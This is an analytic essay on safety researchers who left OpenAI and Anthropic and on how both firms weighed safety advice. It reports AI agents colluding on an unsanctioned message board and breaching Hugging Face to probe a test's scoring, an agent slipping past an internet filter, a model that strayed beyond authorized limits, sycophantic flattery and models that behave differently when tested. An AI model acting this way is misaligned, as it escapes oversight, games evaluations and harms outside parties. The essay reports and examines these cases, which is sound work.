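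Achiam left OpenAI on 24 July 2026, less than six months into his new role. The Taiwanese financial site Anue reported that he said there was no particular reason and that he had been thinking about it for a long time. The heads of safety systems and of ethics left at around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) included all three in a wider wave of departures, along with the chief revenue officer, and quoted one source who called the wave an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. These exits are weak evidence of protest unless those who left say they were protesting.

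### What Adler changed

Adler took OpenAI's charter "very, very seriously" when he joined, though he now wonders whether this was naive. When interviewers asked him which parts he liked, he said he found the merge-and-assist clause inspiring. According to Amodei, Microsoft had already held a veto over any merger for more than a year. About a week after Adler arrived, Murati, then his manager, called to tell him Amodei's group was leaving.

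Adler's first job at OpenAI was product safety. The company had no content policy yet, and its filter for harmful text was very inaccurate. The filter estimated how likely a text was to break the rules, and OpenAI chose the threshold above which a text was flagged. If the threshold is too low, the filter flags harmless writing, and if it's too high, the filter misses violations. Adler found that he could recalibrate the thresholds to enforce the rules better and also make the product more usable. He then worked on a replacement filter and on the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to developers.

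Adler described a harder case, from the spring of 2021, in an October 2025 New York Times essay that DT Next republished as *Moral hazard*. A large customer ran a text adventure game on OpenAI's technology, and the game's stories kept turning into sexual fantasies, some of which involved children or violent abduction. The sexual content sometimes came from the player and sometimes from the AI. By one analysis, more than 30 percent of players' conversations were explicitly lewd.

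After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. Adler says that he and his colleagues worried about users who became intensely attached to chatbots, especially people with mental health problems, and that the team had no tools to manage erotic uses safely. He says they did not object to erotica itself.

The ban is more impressive than the filter because it restricted what a prominent customer could sell. But it may have been easier to get in 2021, when few other companies could offer that customer a comparable model.

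Adler later led the work on dangerous-capability evaluations with Campbell. Most tests of language models at the time used multiple-choice questions. His team built longer, interactive ones, including a game in which a model tries to guess a hidden mathematical result, so testers can check the answer without judging the model's strategy. He thinks the governance team was "pretty successful" at making dangerous-capability tests a normal practice. But he thinks the practice doesn't go far enough, because the companies have no good answer for what to do with a model that is very good at all the dangerous capabilities tested.

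### Adler on competition

Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI in mid-November, a few weeks after Brundage. NewsX reported that he described himself as "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development these days". *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" and argued that even a lab that wants to be responsible faces pressure to speed up when others cut corners.

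In the interview with Labenz, he said that when another developer allowed some use of AI without a guardrail, OpenAI's staff gave that real weight in deciding whether to allow it too. Customers OpenAI turned away could get the same thing elsewhere, so allowing it seemed to add little harm. Once OpenAI has dropped the guardrail, a third company can apply the same reasoning with more confidence, because two rivals now offer the service. Eventually no company has the guardrail, although each one after the first could truthfully say that its own decision made little difference.

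That explains the labs that followed much better than it explains the lab that went first, which has often been OpenAI. Adler recalls a "pretty big schism" before the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Some colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people could use the model to do harm. Others feared that the release would start a race, however safe the model itself was. OpenAI commissioned a panel of superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, to estimate how different kinds of launch might affect the public's reception of the model.

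Adler says that more time spent testing GPT-4 "just wasn't really decisive" for the colleagues who feared a race. Even if every test had shown the model to be harmless, that wouldn't have addressed their worry. Safety preparations did affect the timing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model in 2022 because it didn't yet consider GPT-4 ready.

Adler also doubts that the world can rely on Amodei's race to the top. He would like every company to be better, but he thinks a company that is losing badly is more likely to gamble than to drop out, and no one has a way to stop it.

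He thinks at least some of OpenAI's leaders would prefer to be more cautious but feel they can't. In May 2025 he wished the companies would admit that they were trapped in a "really, really bad equilibrium", though he didn't expect them to. Some company leaders have since come close to admitting it. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint across the industry.

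Executives have a reason to like this argument, because it makes their decisions look forced. But one of Adler's examples suggests that competition doesn't fully explain those decisions. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced some users' delusions, such as a belief that the FBI was after them. The company admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree. Adler says researchers had known of the problem for years and that testing for it costs less than $10 in computing power.

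Spending $10 on a test wouldn't make a company fall behind its rivals. Acting on a bad result could have meant delaying a launch, which costs far more, but OpenAI can't have weighed that cost against a result it didn't have. Inattention seems a better explanation than pressure from rivals for why OpenAI didn't run the test.

Adler also says that as OpenAI tightened its secrecy, safety staff often didn't know which models were coming or what those models would be able to do. He had this trouble even while working on AGI readiness. Safety staff can't object to a launch they haven't heard about, so their silence is poor evidence that they approve. Adler says the secrecy controls later became less crude.

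The staff around Adler had also changed. New employees used to hear that OpenAI was not just a research lab but also a product company. At a safety retreat about halfway through his time there, a speaker instead described it as "not just a product company". By Adler's count, about four of the 60 or 70 people in the room had joined before the company began selling anything.

Still, he thinks employees can have some influence. He told Labenz that many useful safety practices are well understood and require few resources, and that often they need only someone to volunteer and write the first draft. His own record fits this fairly well, except for the erotica ban. For measures that would slow a company down, he wants rules that also bind its rivals, such as a minimum testing period for the most advanced models.

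### The return of erotica

On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI planned to allow erotica for verified adults, which the investor Mark Cuban predicted would "backfire. Hard" (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*). Altman said the company had mitigated the mental health problems among ChatGPT's users.

Adler objected that Altman had offered little evidence. OpenAI published figures that month on how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, but it left out earlier figures for comparison, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the problem had shrunk. Adler asked the company to publish such data regularly, perhaps every quarter. OpenAI has said it takes these cases very seriously, and it has promised improvements.

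OpenAI had a respectable argument for lifting its 2021 ban on erotica. It had imposed the ban because it lacked the necessary tools, and Adler describes it as a decision that erotica would have to wait. If the company now had those tools, his reasoning would support lifting the ban. He and Altman therefore disagreed about whether the tools were ready, and OpenAI had most of the data needed to judge this.

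By then Adler could only argue in public. Wilkins recounts in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler studied the logs of Allan Brooks, a Canadian father who became convinced during obsessive conversations with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Adler was also one of 12 former employees who filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that OpenAI's nonprofit should keep control of the business. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would. Labenz called this a clear win for the 12, but the announcement alone doesn't show that their brief changed anyone's mind.

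### Hitzig and advertising

Hitzig resigned over advertising rather than catastrophic risk. An economist and published poet with a junior fellowship at Harvard, she left on the Monday that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, according to Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*. Two days later she explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted.

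Hitzig had believed that she could help the people building AI "get ahead of the problems it would create". She says that she worked on building and pricing models and guided early safety policies before standards were fixed, but she doesn't name a policy that she changed. She complains that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". She never lists these questions, but most of the essay is about an economic one: how to pay for an expensive technology without excluding people who can't afford it or exploiting those who use it.

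Hitzig worries about advertising on ChatGPT, though she doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself. Her concern is that people have told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, in part because they thought it had no ulterior motive. An advertiser with access to that information could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet understands.

OpenAI had already addressed part of this concern in its stated principles, which said it would label ads clearly, put them at the bottom of answers and not let them influence the answers. Hitzig expected the first ads to comply but feared that later versions might not, because a business that depends on ad revenue has a growing incentive to override its own rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* fairly presents her essay as a statement of distrust.

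She cites Facebook as a precedent. The company promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes it had advertised as giving users more control did the opposite. She thinks something similar may have begun at OpenAI, citing reports that the company already tries to maximize its number of daily users, probably by making the model more flattering.

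That would not clearly break OpenAI's rule, which forbids optimizing for engagement *solely* to earn more from advertising. A company could optimize for engagement and still comply if it had any other reason to want more daily users. This weak wording supports Hitzig's general point more than it supports a charge that OpenAI has already broken its word.

She proposes several alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace a lot of skilled labour could pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else, much as American telecom carriers pay into a fund for rural service. OpenAI could keep the ads but give a board of independent experts and users' representatives binding power over how it uses conversations. Or it could give control of the data to a cooperative like Switzerland's MIDATA, whose members decide case by case whether researchers may see their health records.

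### How OpenAI treated their advice

In these accounts, the ban on erotica is the one clear case of advice that OpenAI accepted and later moved to reverse. The rule lasted more than four years, and Altman announced the change 11 months after Adler left. OpenAI also accepted Brundage's red teaming and system cards, and nothing in his account suggests it had abandoned either by the time he resigned.

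It is harder to find a case where OpenAI plainly refused a request. The limits on Brundage's publishing come closest, but he doesn't describe being refused an exemption he asked for. He says he gave advice about the gaps in OpenAI's readiness but doesn't say how its leaders responded, so it is unclear whether they ignored him.

OpenAI ignored a known risk when it failed to test for sycophancy, but Adler had left by then, and he doesn't claim to have asked for the test while he was there. Hitzig comes closest to saying that the company ignored her, since she thinks it had lost interest in her questions. But she doesn't say she proposed the surcharge, the board or the cooperative to anyone at OpenAI, so its leaders may never have rejected them.

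## David Robinson and OpenAI's launch safety reports

Brundage's teams led the work on OpenAI's first system cards. David Robinson, head of transparency on the company's safety team, later took charge of writing them. He oversaw the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years, and The Atlantic published his explanation, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on 3 October 2026.

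Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes Robinson, who is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, as the link between the teams that build the models and the outsiders who want to know what a model does, how it works and what could go wrong. Any influence he had came largely through documents, so it depended largely on how much those documents could affect what the company did.

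### What a system card and a framework can stop

A system card typically describes the tests that staff and outsiders ran, how often the model gave forbidden answers, how it scored on dangerous capabilities, and what protections the company added. Most of the writing has to happen late, because the results should describe a model close to the one customers will use. By then the company usually has a launch date in mind.

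The writer can still have some useful influence. If he asks for a figure that nobody has measured, a tester may have to measure it. Managers may also prefer fixing a weakness to having journalists read about it on launch day. Outsiders would see almost none of this, because the published card would include only the new figure or describe only the repaired model.

But OpenAI has launched models without waiting for a system card. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the card that August. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 with no card at all, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers to publish this kind of report by the time they release a new frontier model. Developers could therefore have to delay a launch until the report is ready. They could still launch after reporting alarming findings, because the law doesn't require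 them to show that the model is safe.

The Preparedness Framework has more force on paper. The April 2025 version covers dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

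OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, which it must halt until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The framework could therefore stop a launch or the training before it. However, OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are adequate. The company may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as it says so publicly and judges that the overall risk won't rise much.

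The Israeli newspaper Globes says Robinson led the drafting of the framework's current version, while The Indian Express says he helped draft the framework. Neither identifies a threshold or clause that he added or defended. Drafters can have a lot of influence, since the choice between "must" and "may" determines how much discretion executives have later. They may also just be writing down clearly what other people have already decided.

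### The argument against trial and error

OpenAI calls its approach to safety "iterative deployment". The company releases a system, watches for problems, and strengthens the safeguards when it finds them. Robinson objects that this practically guarantees occasional failures, and that they can do more damage as the models become more capable.

An example with invented numbers shows why this would worry him. Suppose each launch has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure. Over 12 launches, the chance of at least one such failure is about 46 percent. Now suppose a failure of the next generation of models would do ten times as much harm. To keep the expected harm per launch the same, the company would have to cut the chance of failure from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Trial and error is poorly suited to this because it reduces risk mainly after a failure has revealed a weak point. If the failure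 is irreversible, such as permanently losing control of an AI system, the company may not be able to try again.

In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), a transcript of his NPR interview, Robinson said the method worked well for chatbots. But he thinks agents, AI systems that take actions in the world, need far more rigour than OpenAI needed "even a few months ago". He said of OpenAI's current level of care that "we're really not in the right ballpark".

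His main example is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI agents broke into it between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

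Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

After OpenAI improved its security, a different control failed. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to a Press Trust of India report that month, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The monitoring system alerted staff but should also have shut the model down automatically, and didn't, according to Globes' account of the essay.

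These examples support Robinson's argument less well than he suggests. Iterative deployment is a policy about releasing products, but one failure happened during a test and the other during training, so OpenAI could have launched its products at half the speed and still had both. The examples do support a broader complaint that the company repairs each control after it fails instead of assuming that any control might fail and adding a backup.

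OpenAI could reasonably answer that it did have another layer in September, since the alert reached people and the company stopped the run. Robinson wants backups that don't rely on someone doing the right thing at the right moment. On NPR he gave the example of an airline mechanic who has slept badly and checks the wrong box. Airlines have fail-safes so that such a mistake doesn't bring down the plane.

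### The two changes Robinson wants

Robinson's first request is that AI companies rely more on safety expertise from other fields. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He says that, to his knowledge, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked professionally on keeping aircraft safe, running nuclear reactors or preventing financial collapses.

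This is the easiest claim in the essay to check, and OpenAI hasn't disputed it in any of its published replies. But Robinson also says the need is fairly new, because today's models are much more dangerous than those of six months ago. That makes the gap more forgivable, since a company can't rebuild its staff in half a year. Still, OpenAI published its first rules for catastrophic risks in December 2023, so it had reason to look for such people long before the summer of 2026.

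It is somewhat ironic to hold up aviation and nuclear power as alternatives to trial and error. As Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out, those industries learned about redundancy and planning from disasters that killed thousands of people. Robinson can answer that AI companies should borrow the lessons to avoid repeating the disasters. Some should carry over well, especially to the design of sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test agents.

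Some methods for checking nuclear reactors won't work for AI models, because a reactor doesn't run differently when it is being inspected. Robinson, who oversaw the publication of OpenAI's safety test scores, warns that an advanced model might recognize a safety test, behave as the testers hope, and act differently once it is in use. OpenAI could then learn little from a high score about how the model will behave for customers.

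His second request addresses this problem. He wants companies not to build systems significantly more capable than today's until new science can ensure that models "will make safe choices when we aren't looking", as Mint quotes him. This asks much more of OpenAI than the first request. The company could hire reactor engineers next month and keep launching models, but waiting for a scientific advance could mean stopping for years.

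It would also be hard to know when the wait was over. Robinson says the industry lacks a full working definition of how an aligned system should behave. Talking Points Memo goes further and suggests that the whole idea of alignment may make no sense. It argues that talk of models "going rogue" is misleading because developers don't know what they have trained the models to do. It compares this to using the wrong kind of paint and then saying the paint went rogue when it didn't dry. Yet it agrees with Robinson that the companies are behaving recklessly, so one can accept his case for more care without sharing his view of AI systems as minds with their own plans.

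### A judgment on the culture

Robinson says OpenAI's whole culture starts from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", though he calls his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. In the published accounts, he doesn't describe a decision that he tried and failed to change. He doesn't mention asking for a launch delay, fighting over a sentence in a system card, or proposing that OpenAI hire a nuclear engineer and being turned down.

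Robinson says he left mostly because he and his colleagues were so busy getting from one launch to the next that they barely had time to consider large changes, let alone make them. There were twelve launches in three and a half years, an average of one every three and a half months.

Press accounts differ on what Robinson said about staying at OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reports him saying that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental shift. Globes reports that he considered staying, and Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which relays Business Insider, reports that he could have stayed. "Should have" would be an admission of regret, which fits badly with his claim that he can do more from outside. In all three accounts, he decided against staying to fight for a different culture.

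Robinson's account is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI refuses safety requests and better evidence that some requests never get made. Unmade requests would limit researchers' influence in a way that a record of refusals wouldn't show. But this explanation would also be convenient for someone who didn't try, and outsiders can't easily tell which is true. Robinson may have specific stories that confidentiality prevents him from telling, as Kokotajlo did.

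He also hadn't set out to steer the company. He told NPR that he had thought he was helping to build useful tools, such as software to manage people's calendars. According to Talking Points Memo, he arrived in 2023 sceptical of both AI's boosters and its doomsayers, and decided over three years that he couldn't rule out the catastrophic risks. His concern carries some weight because he didn't arrive with it. He saw the pace of launches himself, but he relies on what specialists told him about the science of alignment.

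### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told reporters that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving live monitoring of its models. A spokesperson said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". In the replies the press quoted, the company did not say whether Robinson was right about its hiring or about how little time safety staff have.

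Mint reported his departure alongside two other events in OpenAI's safety division. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, had already left, and the company had recently fired three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. These events offer little evidence about Robinson's complaint, because Mint gave no reason for Heidecke's exit and a company may fire people for mishandling information regardless of their views on safety.

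The claim about pausing is more useful than the rest of the reply because readers can compare it with what OpenAI did between August and October.

### The decisions of August to October 2026

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). On 18 August it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it was preparing to deploy. It also kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

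OpenAI formally rated the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The highest danger rating in OpenAI's rules therefore affected who could use which abilities, but it did not keep the model off the market. The framework may have been working as intended, since OpenAI found a danger, held back some of the work, decided on safeguards and then went ahead. But OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. The 2025 version called for a halt in development until the company had specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model, and the company both wrote that specification and judged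 whether it had met it. Outsiders can't tell from the sequence of events how much OpenAI changed the rules to suit Astra instead of making Astra comply with them.

OpenAI's September pause came after its agents had gone somewhere they shouldn't have, though accounts differ on which incident led to it. In one account, OpenAI stopped the affected run after the agent got past the internet filter, and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), instead connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

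The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests. In those tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). If the tests caused the decision, the people who designed and ran them had the kind of influence that safety staff hope for.

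Helen Toner, who lost her board seat after she and other directors dismissed Altman in 2023, thought OpenAI had made a good decision. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she described it as the company realizing it was less sure of its controls than it had thought. She has little reason to flatter Altman, which makes her approval somewhat more credible. But she also said the companies are racing each other and all more or less improvising, and she questioned whether the public can trust them to weigh the risks when a competitor is close behind.

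Even this decision came about a week after the September incident and the day before Altman and other chief executives were due to meet President Trump. A launch that went wrong then would have been unusually damaging for OpenAI. At a less sensitive time, the same test results might have led to a few extra safeguards and an on-time launch. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended shelving the model or the executives decided on their own, so either the rules or the leaders' caution could have stopped the launch.

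OpenAI's conduct before July 2026 is a better test of whether its rules bind it without a scandal. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI lacked definite evidence that the model had reached the High threshold for biological risk, but it treated the model as High and switched on the matching safeguards, though no disaster had forced it to. So the claim that OpenAI's rules bind only after an incident is too strong.

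But OpenAI took that precaution without giving up the launch. Its larger sacrifices, stopping training and giving up a release, all came in the ten weeks or so after it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The evidence is consistent with OpenAI reliably adding protections to products under its written rules, and with its leaders stopping work when a recent failure has made the danger hard to dismiss. Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply are both compatible with this pattern. The company does pause, as its spokesperson said, and a company that relies on trial and error would be expected to pause after errors.

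Robinson left within days of the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which evidently wasn't enough to keep him. He concluded that OpenAI and its competitors need stronger incentives from outside. He told NPR that government could make the kind of redundancy found in an airport or a nuclear plant "an expectation". He has no settled plan for his own role in this. He has hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention, but says the decision to speak out was entirely his.

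The record partly supports him, since outside events seem to have influenced OpenAI more that summer than any known request from its safety staff. Government pressure was still weak when he left. Six companies, including OpenAI, had just promised the White House that they would "self-police", which leaves decisions with the executives who already make them. A new White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had 120 days to recommend what the federal government should take responsibility for.

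## Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon at Anthropic

Two Anthropic researchers resigned publicly in 2026, even though their chief executive, Amodei, had himself called for AI development to slow down. Semafor recalled in *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) that he had said at Davos that AI progress was going too fast and that regulation should force the industry's leaders to slow down. His remarks make it harder to accuse Anthropic's leaders of taking the dangers of AI too lightly, which is what most of the people who left OpenAI thought of its leaders.

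### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from the time the company formed it in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He posted his resignation letter on the morning of his last day, 9 February 2026, and then reprinted it with footnotes in *Why I Left Anthropic*.

Sharma wrote, "I've achieved what I wanted to here." He had studied the causes of sycophancy in AI models and had developed and deployed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He had also written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He was especially proud of his recent work on "internal transparency mechanisms" and of a last project on how AI assistants could "distort our humanity". That project was probably a paper he co-wrote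 on 1.5 million conversations with Claude. According to Business Standard (2026), the paper found that Claude sometimes supported users' beliefs that someone was persecuting them.

The bioterrorism defences are the clearest example on this list of actual influence, because they went from research into the product. But Anthropic employed Sharma to build safeguards and presumably wanted them, so his success shows what a head of safeguards can do when the company agrees with him, not whether he could have stopped something the company wanted to do.

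In the sentence that made the news, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself, in society, and in the organization, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He described the organization as a place "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He doesn't say what the pressures were or what anyone set aside, and he doesn't mention any launch, budget or rule that he wanted Anthropic to decide differently.

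Some press accounts made Sharma's remarks about pressures more specific than they were. Semafor wrote that the safety team faced these pressures, which it linked to bioterrorism. In the letter, "we" seems to mean the whole organization, and he mentions bioterrorism mainly as a problem he was glad to have worked on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took him to be suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, and gave as examples money from authoritarian regimes, work with the US Department of Defense and Palantir, and praise for Donald Trump. Sharma mentions none of these. He also says he saw the difficulty throughout his time there, which doesn't quite describe a decline.

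He may well have had specific decisions in mind. In a footnote, he says he wrote about the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one about planning for "ambiguous and high-risk worlds" and the other about transparency and accountability inside the company. He would like to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevent it, so outsiders can't tell what he proposed or whether anyone acted on it.

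Sharma also had reasons to leave that had little to do with Anthropic. He thought the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", and he wanted to write and perhaps take a degree in poetry. His letter is good evidence of what he built at the company, but it does very little to show that he failed to change any particular decision.

### The pledge to pause

According to Anthropic, the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, about two weeks after Sharma's last day. His letter doesn't mention the policy, so it doesn't show that he was protesting the new version, although the company must have been preparing such a large rewrite while he was still there.

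The new version drops the 2023 pledge to pause and separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund note that the measures moved to the industry recommendations include RAND Security Level 4, a standard for protecting models from theft by very capable attackers. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If two evenly matched companies both followed this rule, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models were.

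Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. In place of the pledge, the company promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and Risk Reports, which assess its overall risk more fully than system cards do. It also promised to match a competitor's safeguard if it works better and costs about the same.

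Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative". Other critics gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly, but argued that people had relied on the pledge and would now find the company's promises harder to believe. The objection is serious because Anthropic now says its strictest safeguards make sense only if other companies adopt them too, which requires companies to trust one another's promises. Anthropic can answer that, because of the escape clause, the old pledge guaranteed less than the people who relied on it thought.

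The change also weakened the position of staff. Under the old policy, an evaluator who found the safeguards unfinished could point to a published rule and ask why the company hadn't paused. Under the new one, she also has to argue about how far ahead Anthropic is, a commercial question that executives know more about than she does.

### Coxon's objection

Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old pretraining researcher who worked on making models more capable, not on safety. He resigned on the evening of 8 September, California time, in a thread of seven posts on X. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the AI industry altogether.

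Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, her Axios interview with him, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean ten weeks at most. Either way, he had little time to influence anything there. Mills doesn't report why he left OpenAI for Anthropic. Anthropic's reputation as the more cautious company may have attracted him, which would make his disappointment more telling.

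He left two months before his first Anthropic equity would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, which could lose value if the industry slowed down. So it is hard to see a financial motive for what he said.

Coxon wrote in his first post that "neither company is acting responsibly", but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. These statements are compatible because he was accusing the company of taking part in a race, without claiming it had broken its own rules. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He expected that pressure to eventually make even a sincere company "skip steps in the oversight process".

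He also worried that models were becoming harder to supervise. He told Mills it was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" that they detect when someone is testing them. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped his colleagues justify going ahead. He concluded that a private company should not be making this decision, and that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

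Coxon's warning is mostly a prediction, so outsiders have no skipped review or broken promise to check, and Anthropic can't refute it by pointing to a clean record. Neither Mills nor Stanciuc reports that Coxon took the argument to Anthropic's leaders before he resigned. His case is therefore a test of what a researcher can achieve by resigning, and it provides very little evidence about how the company treats objections from its staff.

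### Agreement from inside Anthropic

Within about a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and the company was not clearly on track to have one. The 10 percent figure is his personal estimate of something nobody can measure. His remark about the missing plan carries more weight, because he would be among the first to know if a plan existed.

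Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". In its official statement to CBS, Anthropic said that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Then, on 13 September, Amodei told CNN that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on.

The day before, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He was convinced partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, as it increasingly helped to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

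Amodei had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have dangerous behaviour to study. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

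The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, access much like an employee's. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei envisaged giving them desks, badges, company computers, and the right to publish conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not black out a finding because it was unfavourable. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require an antitrust exemption. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

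Anthropic committed only to the first step. Embedded evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but they can't make it slow down. Infobae concluded that Amodei had repeated Coxon's diagnosis almost point by point without promising to slow down alone. The essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on that kind of progress.

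### What came before the resignation

Anthropic had been moving towards this position for months before Amodei's essay appeared, so its publication four days after Coxon's resignation does not show that the resignation persuaded Amodei. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Quartz (2026). In a passage reprinted by To Vima, they also warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

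Staff at several labs made a similar appeal on 28 July in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories the same day, and the letter had more than 1,200 soon afterwards.

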